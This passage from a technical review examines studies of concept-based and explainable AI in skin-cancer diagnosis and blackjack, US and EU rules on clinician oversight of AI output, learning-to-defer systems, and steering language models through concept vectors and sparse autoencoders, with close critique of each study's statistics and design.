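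## Dermatologists using a model that names skin features

Dermatologists spend years learning to describe marks on the skin, with terms such as "scale" for flaking and "plaque" for a raised, flat-topped patch. They should therefore be better at noticing when a model has got a feature wrong than the people judging sparrows, who had only just learned which features to look for. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested this with 12 doctors, consultants and trainees who had expertise in dermatology, using a concept bottleneck model whose concepts were features of the skin.

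Each clinician diagnosed ten photographs of either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a common, harmless growth. The screen displayed the model's diagnosis and its values for 22 features. Each feature had a slider from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and moving a slider updated the model's diagnosis. Six of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the photograph influenced the model's predictions.

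The model was right on 88.5 per cent of its ordinary test images but on only seven of these ten. The clinicians using it got 94 of 120 diagnoses right (78.3 per cent). They recognised 88 per cent of the melanomas and 68 per cent of the keratoses, so most of their mistakes were false alarms, which usually do less harm than missed cancers.

The clinicians therefore did better than the model on these photographs. It is not known whether the model helped them, because nobody made the diagnoses without it. If they would have scored 85 per cent unaided, the model lowered their score.

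### Agreement and well-judged trust

Furby and colleagues measured trust by how often a clinician's diagnosis matched the model's. Clinicians moved at least one slider in 32 of the 120 diagnoses, and 65.6 per cent of these matched the model's first answer. When they moved no sliders, 81.8 per cent of the 88 diagnoses matched.

Herrmann describes over-trust as trust that exceeds a system's reliability, and under-trust as trust that falls short of it. The model was right 70 per cent of the time, so Furby and colleagues interpreted 81.8 per cent agreement as over-trust and 65.6 per cent as close to the right level. This is plausible, because a clinician who moves the sliders may reject a diagnosis after discovering that it depends on a feature she can't see in the photograph.

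But a clinician can agree with a model as often as it is right without agreeing on the cases it gets right. Suppose the model is right on seven of ten images, and two clinicians each agree with it on seven. The first agrees on exactly the seven it got right, and so gets all ten right. The second agrees on four of those seven and on all three of the model's mistakes, and so gets only four right.

The model's accuracy may also have differed between the images the clinicians edited and the others, but Furby and colleagues don't report it separately for the two sets. If the clinicians mostly moved sliders when the model was wrong, it could have been right on 14 of the 32 edited cases and 70 of the 88 unedited ones. They agreed with it on 21 of the edited cases, which would be well above the 14 it got right, and on 72 of the unedited cases, which would be close to the 70 it got right. The same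 agreement figures would then suggest over-trust in the edited cases instead of the unedited ones.

The comparison also does not show that moving the sliders changed anyone's mind. Clinicians chose when to move them, and may have done so because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

The statistical evidence is also weak. The difference in agreement has a p-value of 0.03, but from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in a direction chosen beforehand. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. A simple calculation that treats the 120 diagnoses as independent also gives 0.03, so the test probably assumed independence, even though only 12 people made the diagnoses, from ten photographs.

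The seven clinicians who moved any sliders averaged 78.6 per cent accuracy, and the five who never did averaged 78.0. One more correct diagnosis among those five would have given them the higher average. To find out whether the sliders improve trust or accuracy, researchers would need to randomly assign many more clinicians to the four versions that Bogani and colleagues compared.

### Why most edits left the diagnosis unchanged

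The clinicians adjusted sliders 93 times, but only 14 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis, partly because many were small or exploratory. Furby and colleagues classed 48 as corrections, in which the clinician moved a feature once, to a value near 0 or 1. They classed the other 45 as exploration of the model or as adjustments by clinicians who weren't certain the model was wrong. Fewer than half of the 93 adjustments moved a feature across the midpoint between absent and present.

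A diagnosis that depends on 22 features can also stay the same after a clinician corrects one or two of them. Suppose the features add up to a score of 4, and the model diagnoses cancer whenever the score is above 0. If a clinician removes two features worth 1.5 points each, the score is still 1. She would have to remove a third such feature to change the diagnosis. The clinicians changed an average of 2.5 features on the images they edited.

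Furby and colleagues suspect that the model relied on different features from the ones clinicians use. The edits generally made the list of features more accurate, but not the model's diagnoses. Concept leakage could produce the same result, since a correction may overwrite hidden information that the diagnosis depended on. Either way, the fourth premise of the case for concept interfaces, that changing a concept changes the output as the person expects, did not hold reliably here. Koh and colleagues' knee model did improve when corrected, but the corrections came from the dataset's ground-truth labels.

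A clinician who removes "scale" from the features the model named and sees the same diagnosis learns that the diagnosis does not depend on scale alone. But she may also become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

The clinicians with heat maps made 11 of the 93 adjustments, and none of these counted as corrections. They got 81.7 per cent of the diagnoses right, compared with 75.0 per cent for those without. With six people in each group, the difference was not significant (one-tailed p = 0.09).

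### The same kind of interface in blackjack

In a companion study, Furby and colleagues had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of blackjack. Players try to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. In the last 14 games, a model suggested whether to take another card, stop or surrender. Its concepts described the cards, for example the total of the player's hand or the dealer's first card.

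Half the players had a model that chose the best move 98.9 per cent of the time, and the other half had one that did so 81.3 per cent of the time because the researchers had trained it on a deck with differently drawn aces and sevens. The figures of 99.8 and 96.4 per cent later in the paper are the models' accuracies on the concepts. The table shows how often players chose the best move according to a strategy guide, whether or not they won. In the first game, which they played without a model, they chose it 74.4 per cent of the time.

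| What players had | Accurate model | Inaccurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Visible concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heat maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Players who could see the concepts chose better moves than those who saw only the suggestion (one-tailed p = 0.042). Unlike the skin study, this one had a suggestion-only group, so it is better evidence that seeing concepts can help. But the benefit may have come from fewer mistakes in adding up cards rather than from understanding the model, since one of the concepts was the total of the player's own hand. A group that saw the suggested move and the total, without the model's other concepts, would have tested this.

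Intervening with the sliders did not significantly improve accuracy. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. They were not significantly more accurate than the players who left their sliders alone (p = 0.195) or the groups without sliders (p = 0.27). With the inaccurate model, players who used the sliders did better than those who didn't, which makes sense because there were more mistakes to correct. As with the sparrows, though, the people who made edits may have been more careful. With the accurate model, every group with sliders did worse than the group that could only look at the concepts.

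Card players matched the model's suggestion in 86.7 per cent of cases where they used the sliders and 77.1 per cent where they did not, the opposite of the pattern in the skin study. Furby and colleagues suggest that clinicians treated the model as a second opinion, while less experienced card players followed it when unsure.

Part of the rise in agreement comes from how it was counted. A player who used the sliders counted as agreeing with the model if her move matched any of its suggestions, so each new suggestion gave her another chance to match. Players agreed with the first suggestion 76.7 per cent of the time, almost the same as without sliders. They agreed with the last suggestion 83.3 per cent of the time, but a player can adjust the sliders until the model recommends the move she already had in mind, which would raise agreement without making her trust the model more.

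The skin study also used a one-tailed test for less agreement after intervention, while the blackjack study used one for more agreement. Furby and colleagues offer a reason for the difference only after reporting both results. If they chose either test's direction after seeing the data, that test's p-value is too low.

### Separating AI support from explanations

A larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), measured clinicians' performance in diagnosing melanoma without AI, with a model's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and an explanation. The 116 clinicians who completed every assigned part were all dermatologists or training to be, except for one specialist nurse.

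The model looked for features in magnified photographs. If it found at least two typical of melanoma, such as thick branching lines or black dots near the edge, it diagnosed melanoma. Otherwise it diagnosed a nevus, or mole. The explanation named the features, outlined where the model had found them, and described the evidence for them as strong or weak.

The clinicians could check these features but not edit them. They could still easily work out how a correction would change the diagnosis. If the model had found exactly two melanoma features and a clinician thought one was absent, she could apply the rule herself and conclude that the diagnosis should be "nevus". With the 22-feature model, she would have needed the computer to work this out.

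Each clinician saw 14 different lesions, half of them melanomas, and one repeated image. They diagnosed the same images in each phase, with at least two weeks between phases, and were not told this. Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly.

| Phase | Clinicians' accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI | 66.2% | |
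| 2. Model's diagnosis | 72.3% | +6.1 points |
| 3. Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | +0.9 points |

The first gain was highly significant, but the second was not significant (p = 0.34). So nearly all of the improvement came with the model's diagnosis, before the clinicians saw any explanation. The 6.1-point improvement may not be entirely due to the AI, because everyone went through the phases in the same order and may have benefited from seeing the images again. They also had to select features and mark them on each image in the first phase but not in the second. A group that diagnosed the images twice without AI would have shown how much these differences mattered.

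The model scored 81 per cent on the test set that supplied the study's images, about 8 points more than the clinicians who used it. We can roughly estimate what went wrong from the published agreement rates. The estimate here is scaled to 100 images, of which the model gets 81 right.

| Clinician's decision | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a right answer | 65 | 67 |
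| Rejects a right answer | 16 | 14 |
| Rejects a wrong answer | 7 | 6 |
| Accepts a wrong answer | 12 | 13 |
| Clinician's score | 72 | 73 |

With explanations, the clinicians accepted about two more right answers and one more wrong answer. Agreement with the model's mistakes rose from 63.0 to 67.9 per cent. This increase was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it gives no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch mistakes. Their main problem was rejecting too many right answers, and the explanations reduced this only slightly.

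### Confidence, trust and disagreement about features

The explanations had a clearer effect on how clinicians felt. Chanda and colleagues report that clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by an average of 12 per cent and their trust in the model's diagnoses by 18 per cent. The changes look smaller on the ten-point scales the clinicians used, where confidence rose from about 7.5 to 7.8 and trust from about 6.7 to 6.95, or roughly 3 to 4 per cent each.

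The larger percentages probably come from averaging the percentage changes for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one rating goes from 2 to 4 and another from 4 to 2, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average +25 per cent even though the average rating is still 3.

Higher trust is useful only if clinicians trust the model more when it is right. In the third phase, they could see whether the model had strong evidence for at least one feature. Their average trust was 6.95 when it did and 6.96 when it didn't. They apparently came to trust the model a little more in general without using its uncertainty to decide which diagnoses to trust.

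The study also found that experts often disagree about the features themselves. Chanda and colleagues compared the features that different clinicians had selected for the same image in the first phase, using this measure:

> overlap = (2 × number of shared features) / (total number of features selected by both)

If two clinicians each select two features and have one in common, the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.28 between clinicians and 0.27 between clinicians and the model. A dermatologist who changes the features the model selected may therefore be replacing them with ones that many colleagues would reject. The simulated corrections in the bird and robot experiments mostly avoided this problem because the researchers had an answer for every concept.

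The label "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles melanoma, was especially unhelpful. It was the model's most common explanation for diagnosing a mole. One of the dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen it for most of the moles, and many of the participants disagreed with it. It also gives a clinician little to check, because to decide whether something merely resembles melanoma, she has to make the diagnosis herself.

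### The eye-tracking study

A later study did find a significant gain from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, while a webcam or a dedicated device tracked their eyes. They first saw the images with only the model's diagnosis, then at least two weeks later saw the same images with the diagnosis and an explanation.

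The dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The average gain of 2.8 points amounts to a little less than half an image per person. Among the 25 who used the dedicated eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points and not statistically significant, but an effect of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

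Because there was no phase without AI, the study measures only what the explanations added to the diagnosis. Even that effect is uncertain, since everyone saw the explanations second. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that participants recalled particular lesions. But they might still have been more attentive or more used to the task the second time. Showing half the dermatologists the explanations first would have controlled for this.

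The researchers suggest several reasons why explanations helped more than in the 2024 study. The new model was more accurate, at 86.5 per cent on its main test set, and showed only the explanation it was most confident about. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for each image. The study did not vary these factors separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

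The new model also differed in structure from the 2024 model, which derived its diagnosis from the features. The new model had separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, so that it could also learn from images without labelled features. Its diagnosis was therefore not based on the features shown on the screen, as it would be in a concept bottleneck model. The model could name a feature typical of melanoma and diagnose a mole, and changing the feature would not change the diagnosis. If the explanations did improve accuracy, they may have done so by drawing attention to parts of the lesion, even if they did not reveal how the model reached its answer.

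Eye tracking showed that when the dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times per image without explanations and 16.7 times with them. At about 0.3 seconds per pause, the difference is less than a second. When they disagreed with the model, the averages were higher, at 19.6 without explanations and 22.7 with them. They may have been reconsidering their diagnosis, or difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra pauses.

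Even with explanations, the dermatologists scored below the model's 86.5 per cent, although that figure comes from the larger test set and not just the 48 images in the study. On images from a clinic that had supplied none of the training data, the model scored 76.9 per cent. A dermatologist's own judgement would probably matter more there, but the study did not test people on those images. It also used equal numbers of melanomas and moles, whereas most lesions in ordinary practice are harmless. Neither study by Chanda and colleagues lasted long enough to show whether using such a model weakens clinicians' diagnostic skill.

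### What the law asks of a professional who checks AI output

US law treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation as one reason to regulate software less strictly. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, software has to meet all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
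- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. The document classes dermatology photographs as medical images, along with any other picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, such as a holiday photo that an app checks for melanoma.

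The skin models described above would therefore fall outside the exemption if a company sold them for diagnosis in the US, no matter how clearly they displayed their features. In one of its examples, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules on software that drafts a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, if the radiologist then reviews and finalises it. Software that also analyses the scan to produce those findings remains under FDA oversight.

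By the same reasoning, the two parts of a concept bottleneck model could differ in legal status. Software that calculated a diagnosis from features a dermatologist had entered might qualify for the exemption, but software that read those features from a photograph would not.

The FDA has separate rules for software that does analyse skin lesions. In an order that took effect on 24 April 2026, the FDA (2026) renamed this category "software-aided adjunctive diagnostic devices" and specified that the users are physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. "Adjunctive" means the software adds to the physician's assessment without replacing it. The order also set special controls, requirements meant to give reasonable assurance that the devices are safe and effective.

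The law firm Frier Levitt summarises what the FDA recommends to make independent review possible for software that might qualify for the exemption. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, the patients it is for and the information it needs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. This is sensible, because a doctor with 30 seconds to decide may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation, even if all of it is on the screen.

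Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to make human oversight possible in AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, rather than exempting software that people can review. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system.

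These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is meant for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Neither the US exemption nor Article 14 requires a concept interface. A developer could display the features behind a diagnosis to help a clinician review or interpret it, but might also meet the requirements with clear documentation, training, a confidence figure and a way to reject the answer. Both laws are about whether the professional can review or override the output. Clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study could reject any of the model's diagnoses but still accepted about two thirds of the incorrect ones.

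## Systems that decide when to ask a person

The dermatologists in these studies looked at every image, including those the model could have diagnosed correctly by itself. A system can instead decide case by case whether to answer alone or hand the case to a person. Handing over a case is called deferral, and training a system to do it well is called "learning to defer".

Some evidence supports letting the system decide when to ask a person. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how practising with AI affects skill, cites research by Fügener and colleagues that found AI delegates to people efficiently, while people misjudge what they know and delegate to AI poorly.

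### The cost calculation

Suppose a wildlife survey receives thousands of bird photographs and employs one ornithologist. For each photograph, the system estimates how accurate the answer would be from the model alone, from the ornithologist alone, and from both together. It then subtracts a cost from the options that use her time:

> value = expected accuracy − cost of human time

If consulting her on one photograph counts as 0.03 of a mistake, consulting her on 100 is worthwhile only if it prevents more than three mistakes. The table shows three invented cases.

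| Photograph | Model alone | Person alone | Both together | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82 | 0.96 − 0.03 = 0.93 | Model |
| Ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.80 − 0.03 = 0.77 | 0.88 − 0.03 = 0.85 | Both |
| Misleading | 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 | 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.86 | Person |

The easy photograph is a clear shot of a species the model has seen thousands of times. Having the ornithologist and the model work together would prevent only one mistake in 100. In the ambiguous photograph, a sparrow is half hidden by grass. The model is better at judging faint colours and the ornithologist is better at judging posture, so they do best together. The misleading photograph shows a young bird whose plumage was missing from the training data. The model often names the wrong species, and the ornithologist occasionally gives up a right answer after seeing the model's, so she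 does better alone.

The last choice depends on a difference of 0.01, which a small error in the estimates could reverse. The calculation also counts all mistakes equally. A system for diagnosing skin cancer would need to count a missed melanoma as worse than a false alarm.

In the standard form of learning to defer, either the model or the person answers each input. According to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system defers if the person is at least as likely to be right on that input as the model's best answer. If there is a penalty for using the person's time, the person's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least that penalty. To learn these chances, the system needs training examples that include both the person's answer and the correct one.

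Choosing between the model's answer and the person's can waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which the answer depends on two yes-or-no features, and the model knows one while the person knows the other. For example, four equally common bird species might differ in wing colour and song. If the model has only a photograph and the person has only heard the song, each has to guess the missing feature and is right 50 per cent of the time. Both guess wrong in a quarter of cases, so even a perfect deferral system, which always picks whichever of them is right, reaches only 75 per cent. Combining the colour and the song would identify every bird correctly.

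### How DeCoDe chooses among three options

In *DeCoDe*, He, Zou and colleagues (2025) built a system that chooses whether the model, the person or both will answer. A small network called the gate takes the concept values from a concept bottleneck model and assigns a probability to each option, and the system follows the most probable one. If it chooses both, another network combines the model's output with the person's answer.

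A user can therefore see the values behind the choice. But the model's answer also depends on unnamed values that the gate doesn't receive, so when the gate chooses who should answer, it lacks some of the information the model will use.

Training rewards a right final answer and penalises any use of the person, by the same amount whether she works alone or with the model. It also needs an example of the best option for each training case, which no dataset records, so He and colleagues supply one by rule:

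- If the model is right, the best option is the model alone.
- If the model is wrong and the person is right, it is the person alone.
- If both are wrong, it is both together.

This saves human time, but it is an odd way to decide when people and models should work together. In a task with two possible answers, such as melanoma or not, a person and a model that are both wrong have given the same answer, so combining them could produce the right answer only by contradicting both.

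The rule also favours the model more than the cost calculation does. Of 100 ambiguous photographs like the one above, it would label 60 "model alone", because the model gets 60 right. A gate that learned only from these labels would choose the model for all 100 photographs, although the ornithologist is 20 percentage points more accurate. The reward for a correct final answer may counteract this, and so may an optional version of the rule that divides credit among the options.

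He and colleagues tested DeCoDe on photographs of 200 bird species, skin lesions with two possible diagnoses, and celebrity faces in 256 classes. They simulated all the human decisions by replacing between 10 and 50 per cent of the correct labels with wrong ones. They compared DeCoDe with three learning-to-defer methods that choose only between model and person, and with a version of DeCoDe that had no joint option. All used the same underlying concept model.

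DeCoDe's advantage was clearest when 30 or 50 per cent of the simulated person's labels were wrong. It then gained more from human input than the other methods did, and the version without the joint option became much less accurate. With 10 per cent wrong labels, DeCoDe was only competitive on skin lesions, and on birds it was slightly behind one other method when few cases went to the person.

The model alone was right 35.3 per cent of the time on faces, compared with 80.9 per cent on birds and 78.9 per cent on skin. It had only six named concepts for faces, and six yes-or-no concepts can distinguish at most 2⁶ = 64 groups, far fewer than 256. DeCoDe was the only method that kept improving as the person took part in more cases.

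We can learn little from these results about how real people and models work together. For joint work, DeCoDe uses a program to merge answers that the simulated person and the model produce separately. The simulated person's answer doesn't depend on the model's, so the model can't mislead her as it did with the young bird. Real people's mistakes may also be harder to correct by merging answers. An ornithologist who misidentifies a sparrow will usually name a similar sparrow, and the model may well have made the same mistake.

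### Asking about a single concept

DeCoDe asks the person for a whole answer, even if the model is unsure only about the shape of the beak. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, let the system defer single concepts as well as the final answer. Their model makes a separate decision about each, using these penalties:

| Who answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
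| Model | 0 | 1 |
| Person | λ | λ + 1 |

λ is the penalty for asking the person. To minimize the expected penalty, the system should ask only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than λ. It makes this comparison for every concept and then for the answer, using the calculation above without the joint option. Ordinary interventions depend on the person to notice which concept is wrong and fix it correctly. Here the system chooses which concepts to ask about, and it learns from examples in which the person sometimes makes mistakes.

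In the preprint of March 2025, the clearest gain was on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles. People had really labelled what these pictures showed, while the researchers assumed that they always judged the concepts correctly. With no charge for asking, the accuracies were:

| What the system could defer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Concepts and final answer | 98.4% |
| Final answer only | 91.9% |
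| Concepts only | 90.7% |
| Final answer only, in an ordinary network without concepts | 94.7% |

Deferring the final answer helped because the concept list was incomplete. Even when filled in perfectly, it could not separate deer from cats, for example. The full system gave 81.6 per cent of the final answers itself, but a person may have contributed to many of them by answering its questions about concepts. When λ was 0.5 and asking was rarely worthwhile, accuracy fell to 82.9 per cent, below the ordinary network's 87.8 per cent.

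The bird photographs were a harder test because the simulated people made mistakes about the concepts. Pugnana and colleagues based these mistakes on how unsure the original crowdworkers had been. In this test, deferring concepts had no advantage over deferring only the species. The simulated expert always identified the species correctly, so accuracy was near-perfect at low values of λ only because the system handed almost everything to that expert.

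In one successful example, the system classified a photograph of a Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow and deferred five of the 112 concepts to the simulated person. Grass partly covered the bird's underparts, its back was hardly visible and the shape of its bill was unclear. Some of the person's answers were wrong, but the model identified the species correctly only when it used the five answers.

The penalties don't depend on whether a concept matters to the answer. A mistake about the bill carries the same penalty as a mistake about the species, so the system may ask about the bill even when it makes no difference to the answer. With λ at 0.1, the five questions about the sparrow add a total penalty of 0.5, while asking for the species would have added 0.1. Pugnana and colleagues acknowledge that equal penalties may be unrealistic, since concepts should be easier for a person to supply than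 the final answer.

### When the correction is wrong

Asking a person to replace a model's concept value helps on average only if the person is more likely to be right than the model. The bird model in DeCoDe got 96.9 per cent of its concepts right. A person who is right 90 per cent of the time would therefore lower that accuracy by replacing every value, but could raise it by replacing only those the model has less than a 90 per cent chance of getting right.

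A system could also treat the person's answer as evidence rather than as a replacement. Suppose the model gives a 0.70 chance that a bird has a striped chest, and someone who is right 80 per cent of the time reports no stripes. If their errors are independent, the odds of stripes change from 0.70/0.30 to

> (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 0.58

which is a probability of 0.37. Replacing the value would have set it to 0, as if the person could not be wrong.

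Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) found in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* that even moderate errors in the training labels made these models less accurate and harder to interpret, and made interventions less effective. A deferral system that learns from such labels may also misestimate how reliable people are, because it counts a person as wrong whenever she disagrees with the label.

### What concepts add to a confidence score

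A system can decide when to defer to a person without using concepts, by handing over any case in which the model's confidence is below a threshold. If the confidence figures are accurate, a threshold of 90 per cent ensures that at least 90 per cent of the answers the model gives are right.

Concepts let the system ask a person an easier question. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) describes a model that gives a skin lesion a 62 per cent chance of being melanoma, which is too low for it to make a diagnosis. After an expert confirms that the lesion has dots and irregular blood vessels, the model can diagnose it confidently.

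To choose the questions, the method scores each concept by

> gain = q × (1 − q) × (change in the answer's probability)²

where q is the model's probability that the concept is present, and the change is the difference between the answer's probability with the concept present and with it absent. If that difference is 0.6, a concept with q = 0.5 scores 0.09 and one with q = 0.95 scores 0.017. Unlike the penalties used by Pugnana and colleagues, this score is zero for a concept that doesn't affect the answer.

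The table shows how many cases each model could answer at a 90 per cent confidence threshold. The last column shows the results with a 20 per cent budget for confirming concepts.

| Task | No concepts | Concepts, no confirmations | Concepts, with confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 83% | 37% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 14% | 73% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 37% | 39% |

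Without human help, the models with concepts answered fewer cases on both bird tasks and more on both skin tasks. At a threshold of 80 per cent, the skin cancer result reversed. The model without concepts answered 87 per cent of cases, and the one with concepts answered 37 per cent, or 85 per cent with a person's confirmations. So the main benefit comes from the confirmations, which Joren and colleagues assumed were always right. Judging by the percentages, the test set had only about 70 melanoma images. A fairer comparison would give the model without concepts the same amount of a person's time and let that person answer some of its uncertain cases outright.

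DeCoDe tests more directly whether concepts help a system decide whom to ask. On the bird photographs, He and colleagues compared their concept gate with one that used the image, simulating a person who was 70 per cent accurate. The image gate was slightly more accurate when the person took part in few cases, and the concept gate was more accurate when the person took part in more. On accuracy alone, there would be no reason to prefer the concept gate for a survey meant to use little of its ornithologist's time.

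### When the person's accuracy changes

Most deferral systems assume that a person is as accurate after deployment as in the training data. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of cancer-free cases correctly judged normal, was 82.7 per cent in the early morning and 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A much smaller drop can change whether the system should defer. Suppose the model is 80 per cent accurate, the person is 85 per cent accurate, and deferring carries a penalty of 0.03. Deferring is then worth 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82, so the system should defer. If tiredness lowers the person's accuracy to 80 per cent, deferring is worth only 0.77 and the system should use the model's answer.

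Their solution is to add a network that accounts for whether the person's recent answers were right. It outperformed standard learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though for the everyday images their accuracy followed that of real annotators over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead builds tiredness into training, using a model of fatigue to set how often the simulated person is wrong.

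A system that tracks a person's recent answers learns whether those answers were right only on cases it defers, and only once someone has established the right answer. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist before lunch, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered afterwards. Mou and colleagues' system then keeps using her last known result, although it can learn typical patterns of decline and recovery from its training data. Mou and colleagues also tested the system with late, incorrect and missing feedback, all of which are likely in medicine, where confirming a diagnosis can take weeks.

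People may not be available when the system needs them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) lets both the accuracy and the availability of experts vary, and its method updates its choices as cases arrive.

### Seeing only the hard cases

Deferral can change how accurate a person is. The survey's system learned from photographs of every kind, which the ornithologist labelled when she was still seeing common birds every day. Once the system takes over the easy photographs, she sees mostly hidden, blurred and unusual birds. She gets less practice at identifying ordinary birds and has fewer of them to compare with the difficult ones, so the 0.90 estimate of her accuracy on the misleading photograph may gradually become too high.

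*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this loss of skill when people handle only complex exceptions and serious failures. It proposes that systems track what junior staff can do and send them some tasks just beyond their current ability, even if an AI agent could do those tasks. There is also evidence in favour of deferral. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, reports that Hemmer and colleagues found people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated tasks to them, whether or not they knew it was doing so. But people could do well on the cases they receive and still get worse at the others.

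Sending the ornithologist a few easy photographs would reduce the total value only slightly. In the example, working together on an easy photograph has a value of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the model alone. Sending her five easy photographs in every 100 would reduce the total by 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, the equivalent of one extra mistake in every 1,000 photographs. If she answered before seeing the model's answer, the survey would also have a current measure of her accuracy. She might also catch some mistakes that the model made with high confidence, which she would otherwise not see.

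## Steering language models through their internal concepts

The bird classifiers learned to fill in a list of concepts that their designers wrote. But developers train language models mainly to predict text, without specifying which concepts the models should use. Someone who wants to make a letter to a landlord more formal by adjusting the model's own concept of formality first has to find that concept in the model.

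A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, that its layers update in turn. Each number usually responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), is that the model represents far more concepts than there are numbers in an activation. It can do so if each concept has its own direction, as boldness did in the font tool, and the directions overlap slightly.

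If a model represented concepts with only two numbers, at most two concept directions could be at right angles. Three directions could fit 120 degrees apart, but moving one unit along any of them would also move half a unit backwards along each of the others. This overlap can be much smaller with thousands of numbers, but steering towards one concept may still disturb others.

### Three ways to find the concepts

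The subtraction from the font tool also works on language models if people can supply examples of a concept. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) started with about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. At each layer, they found a vector for joy by subtracting the model's average activation for the other categories from its average for the joyful comments.

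A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that learns to convert an activation into a much longer list of values, called features, and then to rebuild the activation from them. Its training minimises

> (rebuilding error) + λ × (number of active features)

The font tool's autoencoder had to find regularities because it could use only 40 numbers. A sparse autoencoder has many more numbers, called features, but can use only a few at a time, which encourages each feature to stand for one thing. The ones Jørgensen and Hansen used had about 131,000 features, with roughly ten active at once. The features start without names, so researchers usually have another language model read passages that activate a feature and suggest a label.

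Developers can also build concepts into the model, as in concept bottleneck models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model that lets people raise or suppress concepts without retraining it. According to the company, the model performs about as well as others trained on two to seven times as much data. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* explains that every prediction passes through a layer of human-readable concepts. It argues that people using the other methods are looking for controls in a model that may never have had any. Finding a direction that tracks formality doesn't prove that the model uses that direction when writing, and pushing along two directions together may not produce the sum of their effects.

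Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds that capability and interpretability improved as the company trained with more computing power. These are a developer's claims about its own product. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* warns that training internal values to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable even if those concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. This problem is similar to concept leakage in the image classifiers.

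### How hard to push

Given a concept vector v, steering adds a multiple of it to the activation h while the model is writing:

> h′ = h + αv

The later layers then continue from h′. As with the bolding vector, α sets the strength and can be negative.

With sparse autoencoders, researchers often fix a feature at a chosen value instead. Jørgensen and Hansen do this with a method that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used in 2024. The method puts back whatever part of the activation the autoencoder failed to rebuild, so the only change is

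> h′ = h + (chosen value − current value) × (feature's direction)

If the chosen value is 200, a feature at 0 increases by 200 and a feature at 150 increases by 50.

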